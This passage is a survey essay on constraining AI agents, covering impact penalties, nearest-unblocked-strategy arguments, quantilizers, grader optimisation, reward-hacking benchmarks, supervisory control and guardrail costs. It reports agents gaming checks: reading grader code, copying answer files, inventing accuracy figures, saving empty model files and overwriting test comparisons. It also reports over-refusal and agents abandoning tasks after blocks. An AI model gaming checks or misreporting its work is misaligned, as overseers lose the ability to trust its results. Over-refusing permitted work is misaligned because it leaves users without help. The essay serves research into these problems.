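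The weight is also hard to choose here. With the weight $\lambda$ above 1, the agents never finished their tasks, because reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is sensible if the agent can be tested on realistic tasks. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead raises the weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. This controls the long-run rate of harm but still allows some harm, as any limit on an average does.

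Klassen and colleagues point out that an agent that protects its own abilities may still harm others. For example, a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach the tool, but shorter agents cannot.

### When the objective is wrong

A designer who forgets to forbid a harm can as easily forget to penalise it. Designers also reward the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a racing boat in a video game that circled to collect points and never finished the race, and a vacuum cleaner that ejected dust to collect more. A powerful search for the highest score makes such mistakes worse, so some researchers propose quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions.

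Defenders of inverse reward design and impact penalties reply that these methods are designed to make an agent careful where its list of harms may be incomplete, so the list does not have to be correct. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which people correct the reward after seeing what the agent does. On this view, the first reward can be wrong as long as the agent does nothing irreversible before people correct the reward. This is a good answer for a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but a weaker one for harms that the auxiliary rewards miss.

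An agent trained with a correct reward may still pursue a different goal, a problem often called goal misgeneralisation. Classical planners don't have this problem because they minimise the cost function the designer writes. A neural network instead learns a policy that scored well in training, and several different aims may have scored equally well. If every irreplaceable file in the disk agent's training ended in .tex, the agent might learn to spare only files with that ending. It might then delete a folder of family photographs, even though the training program correctly penalised every loss of an irreplaceable file.

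The experiments with a cost limit of zero show a simpler failure. The cost signal was correct, but the trained car still broke the rule in at least a tenth of its episodes with every method in the table. Wagner and colleagues think rare cost signals and noisy estimates are part of the cause. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* did find, encouragingly, that training changes behaviour and that the change can last. But that finding is about how much safer the agents became on average, and the exceptions still matter to a user with one manuscript.

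It is also hard to find out what a trained agent has learned. Anyone can read the value of $w$ in a planner's cost function, but a neural network contains no such number, so designers mostly rely on tests. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without losing a file, the true failure rate on similar disks is probably below about 0.3%. The tests give no such bound for other kinds of disk. Inverse reward design is based on the same limitation, since two rewards that lead to identical behaviour in every test can still assign different values to lava or manuscripts.

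Supporters of changing the objective can fairly reply that external rules have blind spots too. The two approaches are compatible, and many researchers who train agents with penalties recommend using both. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties during training and hard filters when the agent acts, if the filter has an accurate enough model. Wagner and colleagues also recommend adding safeguards at deployment to agents trained with their method.

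## Whether a capable planner finds a way round the rule

When a rule blocks a planner's best plan, the planner looks for the next best one. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the next plan will often be similar to the first and do much the same harm. Whatever made the first plan score well under the goal probably makes similar plans score well too.

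His example is an AI that programmers have told to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and then a new drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers penalise giving people drugs by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, and then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

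More formally, let $U_i$ be the agent's objective in round $i$ and $X_i$ the best plan it can find. The programmers see that $X_i$ is harmful and subtract a penalty $P_i$ that covers it:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$$

The best plan under the patched utility function $U_{i+1}$ seems acceptable at first. Once the agent can consider more plans, its new best plan $X_{i+1}$ differs from the penalized plan $X_i$ just enough to avoid the penalty. Programmers who test the agent right after each patch see only the acceptable plan.

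### Emptying a file instead of deleting it

Suppose the disk agent may use delete(f) only if f is archived or disposable. An engineer adds an action, truncate(f), which empties a file but keeps its name in the directory. Truncating the manuscript, paper.tex, cuts disk usage to 87% in one step, while the harmless plans take two, so the planner truncates it. This does not break the rule, which covers only delete, and removing delete from the model would not have saved the file either.

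Whether another kind of constraint does better depends on what it measures:

| Constraint on irreplaceable files | What it measures | Plan the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition on delete(f) | use of one action | truncate(paper.tex) |
| Outcome constraint: the name must be on disk or tape | names | truncate(paper.tex) |
| Outcome constraint: the contents must be on disk or tape | contents | a harmless plan of two steps |
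| Penalty of 10 for each missing name | names | truncate(paper.tex), at a cost of 1 |
| Penalty of 10 for each file whose contents are lost | contents | a harmless plan, at a cost of 2 |

The penalty on missing names fails for the same reason as the precondition. The two constraints that measure contents work, but only if the domain model records that the truncate action destroys those contents.

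*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this type of failure causal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody aims at it. As long as deletion was the only way to destroy a file, the number of missing names was an accurate count of lost manuscripts. But keeping a name does not preserve the contents, so the count stopped matching the losses as soon as the agent had another way to free space.

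### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects an agent to find a way round the rule when it chooses actions by their consequences, the domain is too complicated to search exhaustively, and the designer cannot say exactly which results are good. He does not claim that every agent will do so.

Classical planners clearly choose plans by their consequences, but the next best plan after a blocked one may be harmless. Before the engineer added truncate, blocking the deletion of the manuscript led the planner to the log and the cache, because its next best plan was nothing like the blocked one. The designer needs a patch for every harmful plan that the planner would choose before the best harmless one. This disk needs one or two patches, but a company's network might need too many to be practical. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* says only that the AI will "often" be motivated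 to pick a similar strategy, which is "maybe just as dangerous".

Yudkowsky contrasts the complexity of the real world with that of noughts and crosses. If a designer forbids an agent to play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them has the same effect. A program can likewise check every action in a small planning model, but not every command an agent could run on a real command line. An agent could destroy paper.tex by moving another file over it, writing a program's output into it, encrypting it and losing the key, or reformatting the disk. A language model that writes its own commands can use any of these methods, whereas the risk with a classical planner is that somebody has described an action wrongly.

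The remaining condition is how well the designer can define a good result. A chess program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its programmers do not have to keep patching the definition of winning. Most human concerns are harder to define. Yudkowsky points out that "poisonous" is one word but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. For narrow safety rules, this seems the weakest part of his case. The disk agent's designer does not need to define everything that makes a disk well organised, because a program can check whether the contents of marked files still exist, provided somebody has marked the right ones. It is harder for a program to check whether an agent has manipulated a customer.

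Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list the strategies an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. If an agent managing a disk may only delete files in the cache folder, it cannot truncate a manuscript, even if nobody thought of truncation.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he largely agreed but took the argument as a reason to reject a whole type of design. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and relies on improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions, because such a system looked doomed. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced agents would end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway, including the approval-seeking agents that Christiano favoured. Developers now train agents using programs that score their work and then surround the agents with rules, which resembles the design Christiano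 dismissed.

### How search wears down a filter

The same worry applies to plan filters, where it can be expressed as a probability. Suppose a filter misses each harmful plan with independent probability $m$. If the planner submits $n$ harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-m)^n$$

With $m = 0.01$, the chance is about 10% after 10 plans, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. A planner that keeps submitting plans until one passes can therefore get past the filter without trying to deceive it.

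The order of the plans matters as much as their number. The earlier formula for a filter's errors covers a planner that draws plans at random and draws again after each rejection. In that example, about 2% of accepted plans were unsafe, however many attempts the planner made. The 63% chance applies to a planner that submits 100 harmful plans before a safe one, which may happen if it tries the shortest plans first and the harmful routes are shorter than the safe ones. Stopping the planner after ten rejections would keep that chance below 10%.

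The assumption that each plan passes or fails independently is also a strong one. A filter that checks file names rejects every plan that deletes the manuscript and accepts every plan that truncates it, so trying a hundred variations on a deletion is no more likely to succeed than trying one. In practice, the number of different kinds of harmful plan matters more than the number of plans.

### Proofs, and planners that ignore the checker

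This arithmetic is unnecessary when a proof covers every modelled action, as in planning task shielding or the shields computed from safety games, because $m$ is then zero within the model, however fast the planner searches.

The model may still contain errors, and a strong planner is more likely than a weak one to run into them. Using an action that wrongly appears harmless often shortens the plan, so a planner that minimises steps will choose such actions more often than one that picks at random among working plans.

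The risk also depends on whether the checker influences the planner's search. The disk planner minimises steps, so it truncates the manuscript because that is the shortest route. If the shortest route were safe, it would never find the gap in the rule. This protection weakens when the filter explains its rejections and the planner uses the explanations. It weakens further when developers train a planner on which of its plans passed, because training reinforces the plans that passed by mistake along with the good ones. *Embedded Agency* is pessimistic even about planners that nobody has set against a checker, arguing that a large and rich enough set of options is bound to contain some adversarial strategies.

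### Quantilizers

If harmful plans are rare among ordinary plans, an agent can avoid most of them by searching less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised a precise method for this, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to $D$, from the best fraction $q$.

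The method limits harm because it can make any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm done by action $a$, including harm that the utility function ignores, and $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks $a$, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose human administrators destroy an irreplaceable file in one clean-up out of 1,000. A quantilizer that copies their plans with $q = 0.1$ does so in at most one clean-up out of 100, and with $q = 0.01$ in at most one out of 10. With $q = 0.001$ the bound is useless, since the agent might destroy a file every time, as the planner that minimises steps already does. The bound holds even if the designer does not know about truncation, as long as people rarely truncate manuscripts.

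MIRI reports that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser to do its work if people rarely would. This answers the objection that an agent that settles for good enough results might do so.

It is difficult to find a distribution to trust. *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from, and how a designer would estimate its expected harm or choose an acceptable risk. *when to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but not mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable when the teacher is an experienced administrator who knows their own bad habits, but less so when the distribution is learned from thousands of strangers' command histories. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

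Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose that administrators erase the tape in 1% of cases and, independently, delete the original in 1%, so that both happen in one case out of 10,000. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately with $q = 0.1$ can raise each figure to 10%, so that both happen in one case out of 100. The bound rises from 10 times the original risk to 100 times, and with $n$ decisions it is $1/q^n$ times. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this, but then the agent cannot react to what happens along the way. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies in Markov decision processes and shows that such a policy can be computed in polynomial time, so choosing the distribution is a bigger obstacle than the computation.

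### Agents that aim for a high rating

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, objects to a common design in which one component (the actor) proposes plans and another (the grader) rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds and train the actor to propose plans that the grader expects to produce many diamonds. Turner argues that if the training works perfectly, the actor aims for high ratings rather than diamonds, and a plan that fools the grader into giving an enormous rating achieves that aim better than any plan that the grader rates accurately.

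Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to mislead his mother, which grows stronger as he becomes cleverer. In 2022, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He recommends training agents to care about the result directly and giving up any scheme that requires people to evaluate every plan an AI can come up with.

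The argument does not cover every plan filter. The disk planner's goal is to free space, and the filter is only an obstacle to that. Turner also distinguishes an agent whose goal is high ratings from one that was only graded during training and may have learned a different goal.

Critics reply that the argument assumes a poor grader. A good grader would check both a plan and the reasoning behind it, and would reject any plan that involved looking for the grader's mistakes. They also doubt that the alternative avoids the problem, because designers who try to make an agent pursue diamonds may get the concept slightly wrong, and a capable agent will then pursue the wrong concept just as hard. The risk also depends on how the actor finds its plans. An actor that considers only plans like those the grader has handled before is much less likely to find one the grader overrates than an actor that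 searches all possible plans for the highest rating.

Turner's side has an answer to the point about mistaken values. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of diamonds does not particularly want to make the error larger, whereas an agent that wants ratings gains from every error in the grader, even when training went exactly as intended. That seems right, but it concerns motives, and users mostly care about outcomes. Outcomes may depend more on the amount of search than on what the agent wants. If one plan in 1,000 fools the grader completely, an actor that considers ten plans finds such a plan about 1% of the time, and one that considers 5,000 almost always does.

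### Agents that cheat their graders

The best available evidence on whether agents find ways round a rule comes from studies of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting how its success is measured instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on realistic tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. One task required searching a large log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls.

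Another case closely resembles the truncate case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, acting as an agent, had to train a model and report its accuracy. The checker tested only whether the report had the right fields and the model file existed. The agent read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and saved an empty file under the right name.

The harder versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts but required more honest work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. For every model, the share of runs with an exploit went up:

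| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This fits the disk example, where the planner does harm because the harmless route is longer. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across 13 models is unlikely to be chance. The two DeepSeek models share the same basic training, but R1-Zero then had reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. Comparing them suggests that training on a score encourages exploits, although their later training also differed in other ways.

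Thaman also tested simple defences, such as hiding the grader's files and checking each step. These cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success about the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. So the models did not generally find a new shortcut when the old one disappeared, which counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's argument. But nobody had told them to look for one, they could still complete the tasks honestly, and most of them date from 2025 or earlier. Thaman expects such defences to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

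Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, come closer to a direct test because they patched graders repeatedly. They first told three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and found that a model could fool the grader on 22% of them. Many of those graders had several separate weaknesses. One task, for example, was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing fake packages, by running a fake process, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answers, so blocking one method would have left the other two.

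The researchers then moved each grader to a separate environment that the agent could not modify, and ran a loop. One copy of a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attacked the grader with its code in view, and another copy patched whatever weakness the attack had used. A patch counted only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded. After up to 15 rounds, stronger models tried to cheat. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as a percentage of attempts:

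| Stage | Honest success | Cheating, code hidden | Cheating, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Patching clearly helped, even against a model stronger than the one that wrote the patches, but an agent that could read the finished grader still cheated in most attempts. The gap between hiding and showing the grader's code was wider on 53 tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics chips. Opus 5's cheating fell from 93.1% to zero with the code hidden, but only from 98.1% to 81.1% with it visible. Much of a rule's protection may therefore come from keeping it secret, which is worrying for rules that an agent can read or work out from what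 gets rejected.

One task followed Yudkowsky's story almost exactly but ended differently. The agent had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. When the graders stopped accepting the agent's own tests, the attacker disabled the function that compared results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, which the attacker overwrote. The fixer then built the comparison into the tests, and later attacks faked the answers, skipped tests or made the program exit early. After the last patch, Opus 5 failed in all three of its attempts with the code visible, but it succeeded in all three against a version the researchers had patched only once.

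The results also show that real misses are far from independent. With the code hidden, 12.1% of attempts succeeded in the final round. If attempts were independent and every task equally vulnerable, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded on about 32% of tasks, but this happened on only 17.6%. Some graders had a gap that Opus 5 found repeatedly, while others withstood every attempt.

Zeng and colleagues instructed the agents to cheat, so their figures measure what a model can do when it tries. Thaman measured how often models cheat unprompted. Neither studied safety rules directly, and fooling a grader is not quite the same as getting past a rule against harm. Outside such benchmarks, AI laboratories have reported that their own agents did things the laboratories had not authorised.

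### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the goal and the rules fixed and vary only the planner. The agent would have an ordinary task whose shortest solution does harm, as in the disk example, and would not be told to cheat. Designers would write the rules in advance and let the agent read them. They would then test increasingly capable models, giving each one increasing amounts of time to search.

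If violations kept rising with capability under every kind of constraint, Yudkowsky would be right about the domain tested. If they rose only under constraints that measure a stand-in for the harm, such as file names, and stayed near zero under constraints that measure the harm itself, the problem would be the measurement, which designers could correct. The test would have to use a real computer with all its commands, since a proof already gives the answer for a small model.

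A companion experiment would patch the rules after each violation and count the rounds until the strongest available model could find no more violations. Zeng and colleagues stopped at 15 rounds. The success rate with the code visible was still falling, by about four percentage points over the last five rounds. Nobody knows whether it would have reached zero or levelled off far above it.

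## How much usefulness a constraint costs

A rule that stops more of the harmful plans often stops some useful ones too. Some losses are unavoidable because the safe route to the goal is longer than the harmful one or doesn't exist. Others happen because the rule also blocks safe routes. People who argue about whether a rule is too strict often don't distinguish these two kinds of loss.

### Necessary cost and excess cost

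Let $c^*$ be the cost of the best plan of any kind, $c_S$ the cost of the best safe plan, and $c_K$ the cost of the best plan that constraint $K$ allows. Then

$$\text{necessary cost} = c_S - c^* \qquad\qquad \text{excess cost} = c_K - c_S$$

The table applies this to the disk agent under the rule that it must archive every file before deleting it. Costs are in steps.

| Situation | Best plan | Best safe plan | Best plan under the rule | Necessary cost | Excess cost |
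|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape online | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 step | none |
| Tape offline | 1 | 2 | no plan | 1 step | the whole task |
| Tape offline, no log or cache | 1 | no plan | no plan | the whole task | none |

With the tape offline, keeping the manuscript takes one extra step, but the rule blocks even the safe two-step plan that deletes the log and the cache. If the job is worth 20 steps of work to the user, the rule's excess cost is 18. The rule also blocks the task in the last row, but this loss is unavoidable because the only way to free enough space destroys the manuscript.

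The necessary cost is never negative, because every safe plan is also available without the constraint. The excess cost can be negative, which means the rule has allowed an unsafe plan. For example, a rule that checks only file names lets the agent empty paper.tex in one step, for an excess cost of −1. A low excess cost therefore counts in a rule's favour only if the rule misses no violations.

Both definitions compare the best plans, which real agents often fail to find. A language model may stop when the rule blocks an action, even though the rule allows another way to complete the task. A measured loss of usefulness can therefore come from the task, the rule or the agent.

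### The most permissive supervisor

Control engineers have a method for ensuring that a constraint removes no more usefulness than safety requires, at least within a model. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) survey the theory they founded. A supervisor watches a system, such as a factory line, and switches off events so that the system never does anything forbidden. It can switch off controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost message.

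Let $L$ be the set of event sequences the system can produce, $K$ the sequences the designer wants to allow, $\overline{K}$ the set of all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ the uncontrollable events. $K$ is controllable if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

In other words, if the system has stayed within the rules so far, no uncontrollable event can take it outside them.

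Often the designer's first choice of $K$ is not controllable, and the supervisor can allow only a controllable subset of it. There is always a largest such subset, because merging two controllable sets of sequences gives another controllable set. Any beginning of a sequence in the merged set came from one of the two originals, and an uncontrollable event leads to another beginning in that same original. Merging all the controllable subsets of $K$ therefore gives the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham call a supervisor that allows exactly this set "minimally restrictive". It allows everything that any other safe supervisor could allow, including the best plan that stays safe whichever uncontrollable events occur. The largest set may be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rules.

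In one example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and a supervisor can close any door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor starts by leaving a door open for each animal. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only the rooms it can return from.

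Like a shield's guarantee, this one depends on the model of the system. The basic theory also assumes that the supervisor sees every event and that someone has already written down the allowed sequences. Ramadge and Wonham leave open how to produce that list. They add that a single best solution may not exist if messages arrive late or events happen simultaneously.

Computation is another limit. The work grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of parts. If each of 20 files can be on the disk, on the tape, on both or on neither, the model has about a trillion states.

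For tasks that end, a most permissive supervisor always exists in this setting, if the empty solution counts. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) shows that this fails for systems that run forever and must keep returning to some state. Suppose an agent runs forever and must keep checking its backups. A supervisor could let it postpone each check up to ten times, or up to a thousand, and either limit satisfies the rule. A higher limit is always more permissive, but with no limit the agent might never check, so no supervisor is the most permissive.

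### Allowing actions is not the same as finishing the task

A shield's minimal interference is a similar guarantee, but it covers only safety. A shield that allows every safe action can still let the agent enter a state where it is safe but cannot finish its task.

Suppose the disk holds only paper.tex and old.log, and the tape has room for one file, which the agent can't erase once it's written. To free enough space, the agent has to archive paper.tex and then delete it, because deleting old.log frees too little. Archiving old.log first loses no file, so a check for safety alone allows it. But that fills the tape, and the agent can then never free enough space safely, so blocking this harmless action makes the agent more useful.

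Ramadge and Wonham deal with this by marking the sequences that complete a task and requiring the supervisor to be nonblocking, meaning that every sequence it allows can still be extended to one that completes the task. A nonblocking supervisor would stop the agent from archiving the log.

A nonblocking supervisor does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) explains that nonblocking means the system can reach a marked state, while the stronger property of liveness means that it will, again and again. An agent under a nonblocking supervisor may query the tape forever without deleting anything, so the planner has to choose actions that complete the task.

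Rules that each allow a task can also block it together. Suppose the tape is online and the original files are back on the disk. The user requires paper.tex to stay on the disk, which leaves the plan that deletes the log and the cache. The auditor requires old.log to stay, which leaves the plan that archives and deletes the manuscript. Each rule alone has an excess cost of zero. Under both, the agent can delete only the cache, which brings the disk to 91%, just short of the goal. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors can safely run together only if their sets of completed tasks do not conflict in this way. A designer therefore can't just add up the excess costs of separate rules and has to test the rules in combination.

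### The freezing robot

Robots in crowds are an especially clear example of a safety constraint reducing usefulness more than necessary. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a planner that looks for a safe path among people whose movements it can't predict exactly. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

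Suppose a path passes 20 people, and the planner estimates that each has an independent 5% chance of walking into the robot. The chance that the path stays clear is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the risk of a collision is about 64%. If the designer has limited collision risk to 10%, the planner rejects this path and every path like it.

People regularly cross busy rooms without colliding, so a safe path usually exists. The planner misses it because it predicts each person's movements separately from the robot's, as if nobody would step aside. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict its own path and the people's paths jointly, assuming that everyone cooperates to avoid collisions. In the example, if stepping aside cuts each person's chance of being in the way to 0.5%, the path has about a 90.5% chance of staying clear, and the planner can accept it under the same safety limit.

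*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) extended the model to people with several possible destinations and tested whether cooperation improves navigation. Trautman's doctoral thesis (2013) gives a fuller account, with 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. The setting is realistic, and 488 runs is a large number for a physical robot.

The remedy replaces one modelling risk with another. A person looking at a phone may not step aside, in which case the planner will have underestimated the danger. Designers of shields face the same choice when they decide whether to assume that another program might erase the tape.

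### What guardrails cost language-model agents

Studies of language-model agents now routinely report usefulness as well as safety, but they define usefulness differently. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) used each benchmark's own measure of whether the agent completed its task on the first try. It tested ordinary program checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, on an airline agent (50 tasks), a voice assistant for cars (100) and an assistant for medical records (300). The agents had the full policy in their instructions whether or not the checks were in place.

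| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

By design, the checks reduce violations of the rules they cover to zero. Success rose in every row, although the airline gains could be due to chance. The medical gain depends on the baseline. With the benchmark's original, more general tools and no checks, the agent succeeded on 64% of medical tasks, which is not significantly different from the 67% with checks, but it broke a rule in 39% of them.

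Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' records. When a check blocks an action, it also returns a message identifying the requirement the action broke, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

The choice of tasks favored this result. None of the medical tasks tempted the agent to break a rule, and the researchers gave the simulated users the patient information that the new rules required. Without that information, the checks would have blocked many tasks, and in a hospital somebody would have to spend time providing it. Some airline customers did ask for forbidden things, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, but the policy requires the agent to refuse, so their disappointment does not count as a loss of usefulness. On 50 further medical tasks, in which users tried to manipulate the agent, Hong and colleagues measured only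 violations because they did not expect the agent to complete these tasks.

A comparison in *DreamGuard* (2026) is more informative about excess cost, because it puts several guardrails on the same agent and the same 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 benign. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Guardrail | Safe results on unsafe cases, of 48 | Useful results on benign cases, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
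| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

If the benign cases were really benign, the agent could have completed them all without harm, so a guard didn't need to lose any of them. SafePred lost 14 of the benign cases that the unguarded agent handled. Most of that loss was avoidable, because TS-Guard lost only 2 and made more of the unsafe cases safe. DreamGuard did best, but its own developers ran the test, and its lead of three unsafe cases over TS-Guard is too small to mean much.

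*AgentGuard* (2026) defines lost usefulness as benign work that the agent could have done independently of the dangerous part but did not do because a guardrail stepped in. This is close to excess cost. Reviewers compared a coding agent's runs with and without 15 learned guardrails. The guardrails prevented something abnormal in 129 runs, and the agent still did all its benign work in 100 of these. It left feasible work undone in 55 runs altogether, including 26 in which the guardrails brought no safety gain. According to *AgentGuard*, the main remaining problem is that the agent tends to abandon the whole job after a block. If so, the agent needs better ways to carry on, and loosening the rules would reduce safety without correcting that tendency.

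### Blocked calls and lost tasks

Some studies count blocked requests or calls instead of lost tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without a written policy. Without the policy, the agent made forbidden calls in 98.5% of the episodes designed to provoke them and refused no benign requests. With the policy in its instructions, it made forbidden calls in 14.8% of those episodes and refused 8.8% of the benign requests. A separate trained guard cut the forbidden calls to 8.2%.

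The policy clearly prevented far more harm than it caused on these test cases, but *AgentPolicyForge* warns that an agent whose benign call passes may still fail the task. A small error rate per call can also affect many tasks. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If such blocks are independent, a job of 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one. A count of calls doesn't show whether the agent then fails the task or finds another way to complete it.

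*SkillGuard* (2026) restricts the add-on skills that people install in coding agents by denying anything that a skill's list of permissions does not include. With these restrictions, the completion rate on benign tasks stayed the same for Gemini CLI and Claude Code and fell slightly for Codex. Incomplete lists can lower the rate by blocking legitimate steps, so a developer could recover some of the loss by writing better lists. The completion rate does not count the extra work of writing them.

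The loss of usefulness also depends on the kind of intervention. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that aggressively rewriting an agent's text made nearly all of it meet the standard but reduced the agent's utility by 22.3%. Checking the agent's actions before they ran had no measurable effect on task completion, although 10.6% of calls were unsafe without the check. One likely reason is that a check leaves most actions unchanged, while rewriting alters all the text it is applied to.

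A small test can miss a real loss of usefulness. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which covers groups of agents working together, counts a guardrail as matching the unguarded system if its utility is lower by no more than the margin of error. On one benchmark, utility fell from 47.6% to 43.5%, which still counted as a match because the margin was 5 points. Across all six benchmarks, it fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, with a margin of 2.1 points. This is consistent with either no loss or a loss that users would notice.

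### Whether safety and usefulness have to be traded off

Hong and colleagues conclude that safety and utility are "not necessarily a tradeoff". Their results support this for usefulness that is lost unnecessarily. A well-aimed check can leave almost all useful actions unblocked, and the message that comes with a block can help the agent complete a task it would otherwise have failed. Sun and colleagues likewise found that agents completed more tasks when they were asked to revise their plans than when they were stopped.

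A better check cannot reduce the necessary loss of usefulness. The only way to reduce it is to give the agent better options, for example by repairing the disk agent's tape drive. Safe plans in Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks typically needed an extra action, a small loss that no guardrail can remove.

Benchmarks tend to understate how much usefulness a constraint removes, because their designers usually choose tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, or count only results that follow the rules as successes. Such tests are good for finding out whether a guardrail interferes with tasks that the rules allow, but they give little idea of how often real users want something that can't be done safely.

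The gains in success also come from correcting agents that make mistakes. A check cannot improve the success of a planner that already finds the best safe plan. The gains should therefore shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. On the airline tasks of Hong and colleagues, checks raised success by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5. But Soteria's largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its test, and its effect also varied with the job.

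Another common piece of evidence for a trade-off is a curve that shows safety falling as a threshold loosens, but such a curve can't show how much usefulness must be lost to make a system safer. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives its guardrail a risk budget for each task. With four language models, a larger budget let through more benign steps and also more dangerous ones. Anyone setting the budget does face this trade-off, but it arises because the guardrail can't perfectly tell dangerous steps from benign ones. A better guardrail could let through more benign steps and fewer dangerous ones.

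### Measurements that would settle a dispute

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks without a rule and 80 with it, failing ten it could do before. Critics want to loosen the rule, while its defenders reply that the agent had been completing those ten dangerously. Completion rates alone can't settle this. Someone has to look for a safe solution to each lost task, with an exact planner if the model is small or with the help of an experienced person if it isn't, and then test whether each safe solution passes the check.

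| Result for a lost task | Number, of 10 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a safe solution | 3 | better tools, or accepting the loss |
| The check blocks every known safe solution | 2 | a more precise rule |
| The check allows a safe solution, but the agent did not find it | 5 | better feedback, or a better agent |

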